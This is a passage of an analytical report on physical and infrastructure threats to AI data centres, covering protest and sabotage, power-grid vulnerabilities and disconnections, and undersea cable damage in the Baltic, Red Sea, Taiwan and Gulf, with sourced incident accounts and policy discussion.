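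American Security Project makes the stronger claim that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at equipment outside data centres, but gives no place or date. Its source is a May 2026 Wired article about police intelligence, so the claim cannot refer to the Mesa explosion, which happened in June. These incidents should not be counted as confirmed attacks until someone identifies them.

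### Gladstone AI's estimate

Small groups have done little damage so far, so the case for worrying about them depends on what a more competent attacker could do. The best-known estimate is in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy on AI and national security. They wrote that an attack costing around $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. They had interviewed data centre specialists and security officials and toured a site with former special forces members. They removed the details of the attack from the public version.

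The long recovery time is the most believable part, since it is similar to the expected waits for specialised grid equipment and for Yandex's replacement hardware. One local event can also destroy a whole building, as an accidental fire did at the French cloud company OVH's Strasbourg site in March 2021.

Cheap attacks have caused expensive stoppages elsewhere. In 2024 an anarchist group sabotaged the power supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin. Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros, though production resumed within days.

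The estimate's weakness is that it describes a successful attack. The $20,000 figure presumably covers equipment but not the skill, planning and luck an attacker would need. Most people who want to attack a data centre probably lack at least one of these. Outsiders cannot check the method, which was withheld for good reason. The result may also depend on the site, since an owner with spare parts or a second source of power could reopen sooner.

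The estimate is plausible as a worst case for a poorly prepared site, but it is little help in judging how often such an attack would work. No publicly known case of peacetime sabotage has come close to it in the more than a year and a half since it was published.

### Is the threat rising?

American Security Project also reports that 61% of surveyed professionals named physical security a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The figure comes from an annual survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals. Respondents actually chose "human threats, internal or external", according to *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026), an article by the survey's author. That category could include a bomber, a careless contractor or an employee who steals data. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) also changed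 the finding, reporting that more than half of professionals considered human threats the biggest risk, when respondents could name several concerns (they picked five in the 2025 edition).

The published results for the three years are:

| Concern | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human threats, internal or external | 40% | 57% | 61% |
| Ransomware | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Denial-of-service attacks | 25% | 47% | – |
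| Data theft or loss | 28% | 43% | – |

Most of the increase in concern about human threats came between 2024 and 2025, before the shootings and fires described above. Concern about several kinds of cyberattack jumped that year too, according to AFCOM's *Ninth Annual State of the Data Center Industry Report*. Respondents may have become more worried in general, or AFCOM may have changed the question or surveyed different people. The war in the Gulf cannot explain the 2026 figure, because AFCOM published its *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) on 25 February, four days before the first strike on Amazon.

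AFCOM does not say in its announcements how many people responded or how it chose them. It releases the survey with Data Center World, a trade show that sells exhibition space and sponsorship to suppliers. This does not make the answers false, but the 61% figure measures what the surveyed professionals worry about, not the number of attacks.

The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, surveyed more than 980 people for its *Data Center Security Survey 2025* (2025). The leading cause of the incidents they reported was trouble with software and network configuration. In its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), fewer operators than before reported a significant outage in the past three years. A small rise in sabotage might not show in those totals, but a large one that stopped data centres from working would be harder to miss.

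Security companies offer weaker evidence. An executive at Salute, which sells guards and other services to data centres, told Bloomberg Government in April 2026 that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. That shows customers were worried a few weeks after the strikes on Amazon. Flashpoint, which sells threat monitoring, warns of an "unprecedented" danger from cheap drones, but the one physical incident it cites involved balloons, and it describes much of the online talk as protest plans and "aspirational threats".

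The FBI appears to take the risk more seriously than before. Cybersecurity professionals told Bloomberg Government that the bureau had increased its contact with data centre owners and operators about physical and digital threats. Data centre companies in the IT industry's information-sharing group were in regular touch with the bureau's office in Northern Virginia, where there are many data centres. CISA had gone largely quiet during a partial government shutdown. The FBI may have increased its contact because of new intelligence, or it may have been responding to public news.

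### Protest and sabotage

Most opposition to data centres is lawful. ACLED counted close to 75 demonstrations against them in the United States from January to April 2026, and the only violent act it described in that dispute was the Indianapolis shooting. Confirmed attacks are very few for an industry that had more than 4,000 data centres operating in the country at the time. However, Lubrano warns that no complete database of anti-technology attacks exists, so every count probably misses some incidents.

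Marches, lawsuits and campaigns to vote out a council are not sabotage. Neither are disturbances at public meetings, even when police make arrests. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes meetings where police arrested residents.

Lawful opposition has also affected the industry far more than sabotage has, and an opponent has a better chance of stopping a data centre through a zoning board than by bombing it. Local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to research cited in Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Many of those projects may still go ahead, so the $130 billion is not a measure of losses.

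Police do not always distinguish violent extremists from peaceful critics. In late 2025, analysts at the Philadelphia police department's intelligence centre wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres. The department had also been monitoring social media posts that criticised the sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Critics of similar federal and local work fear that the label "anti-tech extremism" could lead to surveillance of peaceful campaigners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*.

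Security is also a reason to distinguish carefully between people who oppose data centres and people who plan to attack them. The Soufan Center, a research group, found threatening language in only a small fraction of the online discussion of data centres it examined. The Counter Extremism Project advises police to look for a specific target, scouting and the means to attack, because watching everyone who dislikes data centres would make the few dangerous people harder to find. A member of the public reported Pendley, and people who expect the police to treat them as suspects may be less willing to call.

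## Attacks through the electricity supply

An AI data centre depends on electrical equipment far outside its fence, most of which belongs to utilities. An attacker who cannot get into the site may still be able to shut it down by cutting its power. A power cut normally leaves the chips and stored data intact, so the harm depends on how long the backup lasts and how quickly the utility can restore supply. Saboteurs have caused blackouts of several days in the United States and Germany, although none of the well-documented cases stopped an AI data centre. Data centres can also endanger the grid by disconnecting in large numbers at once. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected within two minutes.

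### From the power station to the racks

High-voltage lines lose less electricity over long distances, so the voltage stays high until the power is near the data centre. A substation then lowers it, and the site's own transformers lower it further. Cables carry the power to the data halls, the rooms that hold the racks. A large campus may have several incoming lines, but lines that share a substation can fail together.

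An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the incoming power and the racks. It usually consists of batteries that supply power the moment the voltage drops and typically last minutes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that the batteries only have to carry the site through a brief disturbance, or until the diesel generators start. The generators can run as long as they have fuel, and operators commonly store enough for a day or two.

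Fuel is a much bigger problem for an AI campus than for an ordinary data centre. Suppose a one-gigawatt site runs entirely on diesel for a day:

- One gigawatt for 24 hours is 24 million kilowatt-hours.
- A generator gets about 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon, so the site burns about 1.7 million gallons.
- A road tanker holds about 9,000 gallons, so that is roughly 190 tanker loads.

A tanker would have to arrive every seven or eight minutes, day and night, whereas a traditional ten-megawatt data centre could run on two tankers a day.

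Deliveries on that scale would be hard to arrange at any time, and harder in a regional blackout, when hospitals, water companies and other data centres would want diesel too. Generators can therefore power a gigawatt site through an outage of several hours, but they cannot replace the grid for a week. In a long outage, they mainly give the operator time to save the model it is training, move users' requests to other sites and shut down in an orderly way. The operator could also make the fuel last longer by pausing training while continuing to serve users.

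To avoid depending on the grid, some developers build a power plant next to the data centre, typically gas turbines with batteries. Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, in *Electrotech Moneyball*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University, expect on-site and neighbouring plants to meet 25% to 33% of the growth in data centre demand through 2030. A site that can disconnect from the grid and keep running does not stop when a distant line fails. But gas comes through a pipeline, and few sites could store much of it, so a gas-powered site still depends on an outside supply. A site with both a grid connection and its own plant is safer, provided either one can carry the full load.

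In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa prefers power sources that rarely or never need refuelling, such as nuclear, geothermal, and solar with batteries. This is partly because American allies in the Indo-Pacific generate much of their electricity from fuel delivered by sea, and an enemy could blockade those deliveries.

### Why transformers take so long to replace

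A utility can often repair a damaged line in days, but it may wait years for a new large transformer. Manufacturers build these transformers to order because voltage, capacity and dimensions differ between substations. Each can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving it requires special vehicles and a planned route. Few factories make them, and those factories have a backlog of orders from data centres, new power plants and utilities with ageing equipment.

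Benich and colleagues report that the wait for transformers in general was eight to ten weeks before 2020 and is now well over a year. For large transformers, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two and a half years in mid-2025, longer than it takes to build a whole AI campus. Benich and colleagues also report that some 40 million American transformers, about half of those installed, are past their expected service life. Most of these are small neighbourhood units, but their makers compete with makers of large transformers for some of the same steel and skilled workers.

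Even when a new transformer will take a long time to arrive, a utility may be able to restore power sooner by installing a spare or sending power by another route. Rerouting needs unused capacity in the network, though, and the United States is adding little. According to Benich and colleagues, it built 322 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, while the Department of Energy thinks it needs 5,000 miles a year.

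### Sabotage of the grid

Two American attacks show that the effect of damaging a substation depends heavily on whether the utility can reroute power. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, which supplies part of Silicon Valley. They damaged 17 transformers, which took almost a month and about $15 million to repair. The utility rerouted power, so customers noticed little. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for four days. The county declared a state of emergency and imposed a curfew.

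After Metcalf, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid and NERC, ordered a mandatory standard for physical security. It requires owners of the most important substations to assess the threats to them and plan how to protect them. After Moore County, FERC told NERC to review whether the standard covered enough sites. The standard applies only to substations whose loss could destabilise a wide area, so it probably did not cover the two in Moore County. For the same reason, it might not cover a substation that mainly serves one data centre.

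The Berlin arsonists who named AI among their reasons set fire to power cables in the south-west of the city on 3 January 2026. Besides the 45,000 homes, more than 2,200 businesses, including 74 care homes, lost electricity, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026). It was Berlin's longest blackout since 1945. The German broadcaster DW (2026) described cold flats, disrupted railways and widespread internet failures, and reported that two-thirds of the households still had no power two days later. The city declared an emergency, about 40 soldiers joined the relief effort, and the government promised to pay hotel bills. Engineers finished a temporary repair on 7 January.

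A far-left network called the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility for the arson in a letter that the authorities consider genuine. The group complained of the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. It called the arson self-defence against the destruction of the planet. It also argued that building more AI infrastructure would help authoritarian governments by turning cities into "smart city" metropolises, Computer Weekly reported. The group's complaints also covered fossil fuels and the people it calls rulers.

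Some people suspected Russia, but a second letter from the Vulkangruppe rejected this, according to *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin*, a set of questions that Mihalic, von Notz and other Green members of the German parliament put to the government. The group's denial is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the group's record. An answer from the Senat von Berlin, the city's government, lists a fire at electrical equipment and a radio mast in May 2025, which the Vulkangruppe also claimed, and an attack on pylons that September, which blacked out a large area of south-east Berlin. A group using the same name had claimed the 2024 attack on the power supply of Tesla's factory.

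The arson would have been a poor way to hurt the AI industry, because a data centre in the area would have had batteries and generators, which most of the flats lacked. The four-day repair is more worrying for AI companies, because most sites' stored fuel would have run out sooner. A gigawatt campus running on diesel for all four days would have needed about 760 tanker loads.

### When data centres leave the grid together

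Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. When a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, generators briefly produce too much power, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. A large enough rise can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. Grid operators have always planned for the sudden loss of a big power station but, according to NERC, not for the loss of this much demand at once.

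Data centres first dropped off the grid together on a large scale in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, when a device on a power line failed and caused a series of very brief voltage drops. The utility's protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but data centres in the area still switched to their backup systems, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The loss was spread across about 60 separate connections (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*, NERC presentation). Some of the data centres had controls that kept them on backup until a person switched them back, so most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours. Operators had to lower the voltage, but there was no blackout.

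A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much bigger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, says that a line failed at 7.56 am and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the demand it was serving, though the two estimates add up to slightly more. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The data centres reconnected within half an hour.

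All three faults were accidents, and none caused a blackout. But a small fault, accidental or deliberate, can now set off a far larger disturbance. The demand that might react together is also growing. PJM (2026) reports that it already serves about ten gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030.

Owners design their data centres to protect the computers by switching to backup power at the first sign of a disturbance. Each owner loses little by doing this, but when dozens do it together, they put the whole grid at risk. The chair of PJM's operating committee said of data centres that after an ordinary fault of this kind "they should not disconnect from the grid". The remedy is a ride-through requirement, a rule that a site must stay connected during short disturbances. Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect too early, and PJM agreed voluntary ride-through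 guidelines for them in 2019.

In 2025 NERC recommended better practices to grid companies, and their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger warning, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at the highest of its three levels. The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data on how each data centre reacts to faults, studying what would happen if many disconnected at once, testing new sites, installing recording devices and setting up direct communication with data centre operators. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC issued the alert because demand can fall or swing within seconds, which leaves little or no time to respond. Companies had to report back by 3 August, but they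 face no penalty for ignoring the actions.

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, required NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. The largest disconnection so far happened six days later. By mid-October, the draft standards had passed NERC's industry ballot. They would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

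NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and the data that planners need, but they will not require data centres to ride through faults. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through rules in 2027. Some regions are moving sooner. Texas approved its own ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). PJM wants its rules to take effect on 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM says the rules would have made the July event less severe if data centres had already been following them.

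The 50-megawatt threshold may also leave a gap, because a group of small data centres with the same settings can disturb the grid as much as one large campus. In May, NERC was still considering a limit of 20 megawatts. The connections that dropped off in July 2024 lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each, about 25 on average. Some of these probably belonged to larger sites that the standards would cover, but many may have belonged to sites below the threshold.

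Data centres can help the grid when they cut their demand by arrangement. According to Benich and colleagues, Google has agreed with five American utilities to cut data centre demand by up to one gigawatt when the grid is short of power. The grid operator knows about such cuts beforehand and can plan around them.

### Equipment with remote connections

The batteries and solar farms that now supply many data centres contain small computers. An inverter, for example, converts the direct current from a battery or solar panel into the alternating current that the grid uses, and software controls how it responds to changes in voltage. Manufacturers often keep a remote connection to the device after selling it, to monitor it and install updates. Benich and colleagues point out that the same connection could let someone change how the equipment runs or turn it off. If thousands of devices take updates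 from one source, they could all fail together.

Much of this equipment is Chinese. Chinese exporters accounted for two-thirds of the world's inverter shipments in 2024, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. Buyers have also found cellular radios in Chinese batteries and inverters whose specifications did not list them. Benich and colleagues think poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation than espionage, but an undocumented radio could still give an attacker access.

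The clearest case of an attack on such equipment came in December 2025, when Russian state hackers attacked more than 30 energy sites connected to the Polish grid. Benich and colleagues call it the first documented attack on small, dispersed power sources on this scale. The hackers targeted control equipment rather than the solar panels. Poland had no blackout, so the attack is better evidence of what Russia is willing to try than of how much damage it could do.

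Chinese military writings list energy systems among the priority targets for cyberattack. Krejsa calls the grid "the strategic chokepoint" in the competition over AI and predicts that China will take more interest in it as AI becomes more important. But as CISA's 2024 warning suggested, a conflict over Taiwan would give China enough reason to target the grid even if it supplied no AI data centres.

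Benich and colleagues argue that the United States should restrict the parts that can be controlled remotely before it worries about passive hardware. They sort equipment into three tiers:

| Tier | Equipment | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most consequential digital controls, such as inverter software and battery management systems | Tight domestic control |
| 2 | Parts that allied countries can supply in sufficient quantity | Buy from trusted allies |
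| 3 | Passive hardware, such as battery cells and solar panels | Buy worldwide, with safeguards |

Benich and colleagues base their reasoning on how fast each kind of harm would arrive. If China stopped selling solar panels, those already installed in the United States would keep producing electricity, and the country would have time to find other suppliers. If someone shut down the control software, the effects could be immediate. A ban on all Chinese parts would also slow construction of the power supplies that data centres need, which the researchers regard as a danger in itself.

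The priority seems right, but the line between the tiers is less clear than the table suggests. An unlisted radio can turn a supposedly passive part into a connected one, so buyers would have to inspect tier 3 equipment rather than rely on its label. Domestic control would not stop hackers. In 2020, Russian hackers got into thousands of organisations by hiding malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company. An American inverter maker with a badly protected update system would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

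Enforcement is another difficulty. Krejsa says federal cybersecurity oversight reaches only 10% to 20% of the American electricity system, although his source dates from 2019. The rules focus on large power stations and high-voltage lines, so they don't cover much of the new equipment, including many of the batteries and generators that data centres install for themselves. Benich and colleagues suggest that Virginia and Texas could act first by setting security conditions for equipment that connects to their grids. Both states have so many data centres that manufacturers might adopt the same standards for the rest of the country.

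## Damage to undersea cables

The cables that link data centres to users on other continents lie on the seabed, where fishing gear or a ship's anchor damages a cable two or three times a week. The network usually compensates, and most users never notice. But a run of breaks in the Baltic Sea and around Taiwan since 2023 has made governments suspect Russia and China of cutting cables deliberately. Courts in Finland and Taiwan have sentenced seafarers to prison for such damage, although no public evidence shows that Russia or China ordered it. In October 2026 Iran openly threatened the cables that serve data centres in the Gulf.

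### How cables work and how crews repair them

Undersea cables carry over 99% of the data that travels between continents, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), a United Nations agency. Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* notes that a cable can be as thin as 17 millimetres. Its pairs of glass fibres carry pulses of laser light, and amplifiers on the seabed strengthen the signal. The newest cables carry hundreds of terabits a second. At each end, a landing station on the coast powers the cable and connects it to networks on land.

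When a cable breaks, operators move its traffic to other cables, often automatically. Users notice if the other cables are full or if the new route is much longer. Engineers locate the break by sending a pulse of light from the shore and timing its reflection. A repair ship then lifts both ends of the cable, splices in a new length and lowers it back to the seabed. A repair costs £500,000 to £1 million on average, according to the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the cable industry's main safety body.

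Splicing a damaged cable usually takes less time than waiting for a ship and a permit. Only about 20 of the world's roughly 60 cable ships are kept ready for repairs. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026) lists this limited repair capacity among the network's main weaknesses, along with too few spare routes and gaps in maritime law. The average wait before a repair began rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, according to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem*. Digital Watch attributes the slowdown to regulation and permits, and reports that the longest delay was 947 days.

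### How many breaks are accidents

ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) reports 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide. Accidental human activity, mostly fishing and anchoring, causes 70% to 80% of them, and natural hazards and equipment failures cause most of the rest. Dragged anchors cause about 60 faults a year. The total has stayed level while the network grew from 1 million kilometres in 2014 to about 1.7 million in 2025, so faults per kilometre have fallen by around two-fifths.

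The ICPC attributes less than 1% of cable damage, or fewer than two faults a year, to theft, vandalism and incidents whose intent nobody could verify. It also believes that no state has verifiably sabotaged a cable since the Second World War, though it describes this as anecdotal and has no data on it.

These figures are good evidence that an unexplained break is probably an accident. They are weaker evidence about a particular ship that crosses several cables with its anchor down, because the ICPC does not investigate causes. They also come from peacetime. In 1914 Britain cut Germany's cables to force German messages onto networks that Britain controlled, and a state at war today might cut cables for similar reasons.

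### The Baltic Sea

In November 2024, two Baltic cables broke within about a day of each other, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Sweden and Lithuania. Suspicion fell on the Chinese cargo ship Yi Peng 3, but Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether its crew had dropped the anchor on purpose. According to the International Cable Protection Committee, neither break interrupted service, and crews repaired both cables within two weeks.

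The damage on Christmas Day 2024 was much worse. The Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and broke four internet cables and Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months. The cable's owners want about €105 million from three of the ship's officers, roughly half for repairs and half for lost income, according to Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*.

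Finland charged the three officers, but the case nearly failed over which country could try them. The damage happened in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the sea beyond its territorial waters where it controls resources but foreign ships sail freely. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the defendant's home country may prosecute after a collision or other "incident of navigation" there.

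In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor had fallen because its securing mechanism failed. It classed the damage as an incident of navigation and dismissed the case. Marine Technology News (2025) reported that prosecutors had built their case on alleging that the crew were grossly negligent over a worn winch, and had no firm evidence that anyone dropped the anchor deliberately.

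The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the anchor's fall could be an accident, but treated the crew's later conduct separately. Finnish authorities called the ship at 3.20 pm, and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up. The ship then sailed on for more than three hours and broke four more cables. Those four would not have broken if the ship had stopped to check, according to a summary of the judgment in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings. The court held that this was no longer an incident of navigation, and that Finland could try the officers because the harm occurred there.

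The ruling did not decide whether the officers were guilty. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported that all three had already left Finland and that a request for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court followed in October.

Sweden reached a different result with the Vezhen, a cargo ship whose anchor broke a cable to Latvia in January 2025. Prosecutors released the ship about a week later. They blamed a combination of weather, faulty equipment and crew mistakes, according to Savenko (2026) on the Russian trade site Pronedra.

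#### The Fitburg verdict

The strongest finding that cable damage in the Baltic was intentional concerns the Fitburg, a cargo ship that damaged two telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia on 31 December 2025 while sailing from St Petersburg to Israel. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted the captain and the boatswain of aggravated sabotage. It sentenced the captain, a Russian, to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain, an Azerbaijani, to two years and ten months.

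Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning:

- The anchor's locking mechanism worked, and the anchor was up when the ship left port.
- The drag marks on the seabed continued back to the edge of Russian waters, so someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left them.
- The ship dragged its chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometres, across nine cables and a gas pipeline.
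- The boatswain helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact.

The court inferred that the captain and the boatswain must have known the anchor was down, though the prosecution never alleged that the captain had ordered it lowered or that the boatswain had lowered it. The court also found that the act was meant to do society as much harm as possible, and that only chance had limited the damage. Both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's right to try them, according to The Straits Times' *Finland court convicts Fitburg captain and crew member* (2026). The verdict was not final when the court announced it.

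#### Sabotage or bad seamanship?

European governments disagree about the cause of the Baltic breaks. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) reports that authorities in the region have blamed Russia. Western officials also say that the Russian military tried to test new technology for disabling cables in 2026, and the CIA reportedly warned Poland that Russia might damage the cables between Europe and the United States. However, before the Fitburg verdict, officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication, The Record, that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents.

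Many of the suspect ships belong to Russia's "shadow fleet", up to 1,000 ageing vessels with obscure owners that carry oil and other goods subject to sanctions. The fleet's involvement is consistent with both accident and sabotage, because poor maintenance would make accidents more likely, but a state that wanted to deny sabotage might also choose such ships. The Fitburg verdict is better evidence of intent, though only for one crew. Savenko notes that the court's public statement did not establish any role for the Russian state.

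### The Red Sea

War has delayed cable repairs in the Red Sea, though nobody is known to have targeted a cable there. In February 2024 Yemen's Houthi movement hit the cargo ship Rubymar with a missile. The crew abandoned the ship, and as it drifted, its anchor probably cut three cables. One telecoms company estimated that the cuts affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. The first cable was not back in service until about five months later, partly because repair crews needed permission to work in waters that rival Yemeni authorities claimed. ICPC's *Message from the International Cable Protection Committee* urged governments to speed up permits and protect repair ships.

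In September 2025 more cables failed near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Microsoft rerouted the affected traffic and warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect longer delays. The ICPC thought a ship's anchor was the likely cause.

### Taiwan

The most serious outage for ordinary people was on Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast. In February 2023 both of its main cables to Taiwan failed within a week, and it took about 50 days to restore the first. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) reports that residents struggled to book medical appointments, and some bought Chinese SIM cards to get a signal near the shore. A microwave radio link kept the islands online at far below normal capacity. Taiwanese authorities linked both breaks to Chinese vessels, but Tong says public evidence did not establish that Beijing ordered them.

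Later investigations produced very different outcomes:

| Ship | Damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shunxing 39 | International cable off northern Taiwan, January 2025 | Ship left before the coast guard could board it |
| Hong Tai 58 | Cable to the Penghu islands, February 2025 | Captain sentenced to three years for deliberate damage |
| Chinese fishing boat | Cable off Matsu, October 2025 | Captain deported in January 2026 |
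| Hai Hong Gong 66 | Cable off Dongyin island, March 2026 | No charges against the captain |

Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition (2026) reported the deportation. CNA's *台馬3號海纜損壞案 工作船長罪嫌不足連江地檢不起訴* (2026) reported that the captain of the Hai Hong Gong 66, a Chinese work barge, had been in touch with staff of Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's main telecoms company, before starting work. Prosecutors decided that this made it hard to prove either intent or negligence.

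Hsu (2026), a former Taiwanese legislator, told a US congressional commission that China was running a sabotage campaign against the island's cables. The number of incidents makes that plausible, but the case of the Hai Hong Gong 66 is a reason not to count every Chinese ship as part of the campaign. A larger danger is that many cables could fail together. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) treats mass sabotage of Taiwan's cables as one of two main scenarios short of war. Tong points out that Taiwan's chip industry uses international links to coordinate design, manufacturing and shipping, so a long outage could also disrupt the supply of AI chips.

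### Iran's threat to the Gulf's cables

Seven months after its drones hit Amazon's data centres, Iran extended its threats to undersea cables. On 11 October 2026 Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported a warning from the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Ten days later a Revolutionary Guards official said that Iran could target seven cables under the Strait of Hormuz if its own infrastructure were attacked. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans for attacking cables, but did not say how or where it would act, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

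One of them said that Iran would also try to prevent repairs. That is the most worrying part of the threat, because cable networks rely on crews fixing one break before the next occurs. Even without attacks on repair ships, a war would raise their insurance costs and delay their permits.

Cuts in the Strait of Hormuz would do little damage to the global internet, since less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait. The Gulf states would suffer more, although they also have land routes. The International Cable Protection Committee counted five active cable segments in the strait in May, fewer than Iran claims. Two cables there land in Iran, so Iran might cut off some of its own traffic if it attacked cables in the strait. The Red Sea is a more important route, carrying about 10% of traffic between regions. Iran has not publicly threatened the cables there, but its Houthi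 allies could help it reach them.

Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, thinks the threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press the US government to avoid another war. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on sea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030.

### Which AI uses depend on cables

A chatbot needs very little bandwidth. Suppose a million people overseas are using one at the same moment. Each receives 50 tokens a second, tokens being the fragments of words that a model writes, and each token takes up four bytes:

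- 1,000,000 users × 50 tokens × 4 bytes = 200 million bytes a second
- 200 million bytes × 8 bits = 1.6 gigabits a second (Gbit/s)

A new cable that carries 250 terabits a second could handle more than 100,000 times as much traffic. Addressing and encryption add data, and images and video need far more of it than text. But even if the traffic were 100 times heavier, it would fill less than 0.1% of the cable.

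One broken cable is therefore unlikely to leave too little capacity for an AI service. A detour of 10,000 kilometres would add about a tenth of a second to each round trip, which matters little to a chatbot's user but more to an AI agent that sends hundreds of requests back and forth to finish a task. A place loses the service only when nearly all its links fail, as happened on Matsu. A backup link might then have enough capacity for text, but hospitals, banks and other users would want it too.

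Training can involve far larger transfers. The chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange moves two terabytes (16 terabits), which takes 16 seconds on a link of one terabit a second.

When all the chips training a model are on one campus, the data they exchange never leaves it, so a cut undersea cable would not interrupt training. The developer needs outside links mainly to bring in data, supervise the run and copy out the results, and most of this can be delayed or done another way. In 2025, for example, Chinese engineers reportedly carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train a model there.

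Training across several sites is more sensitive to the connection between them. If two sites took 16 seconds to compute each training step and then waited 16 seconds to exchange updates, losing half the link's capacity would lengthen each step from 32 seconds to 48. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the updates, exchanging them less often or continuing to compute during the exchange. Sites on the same continent can also be connected without undersea cables. Microsoft, for example, links its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia over land.

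Selling AI services abroad depends on cables the most. The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have far more capacity than the UAE's population is likely to need, so much of its business would have to come from other countries. If its international links failed, the owner might use the chips for training until the links were repaired. A company that already had copies of its model in other regions could also serve its customers from there, if those sites had spare chips.

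### Who owns and builds the cables

A state that cannot or will not cut a cable may still gain from controlling it. Telecoms companies once owned most international cables, usually jointly. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now pay for many of the new ones and use most of the capacity on the busiest routes. Control of even a single cable can be split, because its owner may not own the landing station or manage its operation, as the Senate Commerce Committee explains.

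Four companies build most long-distance cable systems: SubCom in the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks in France, NEC in Japan and HMN Technologies in China. CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* (2024) reports that HMN, which once belonged to Huawei, supplied 18% of the cable laid worldwide over four years, by length. American officials fear that a Chinese builder or repair company could tap a cable or leave itself a way to disrupt it. Encryption protects the content of most traffic from a tap but does not prevent disruption. The Cipher Brief reported that in July 2025 the chairs of three House committees asked the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon how far their cables depended on Chinese builders or repair companies.

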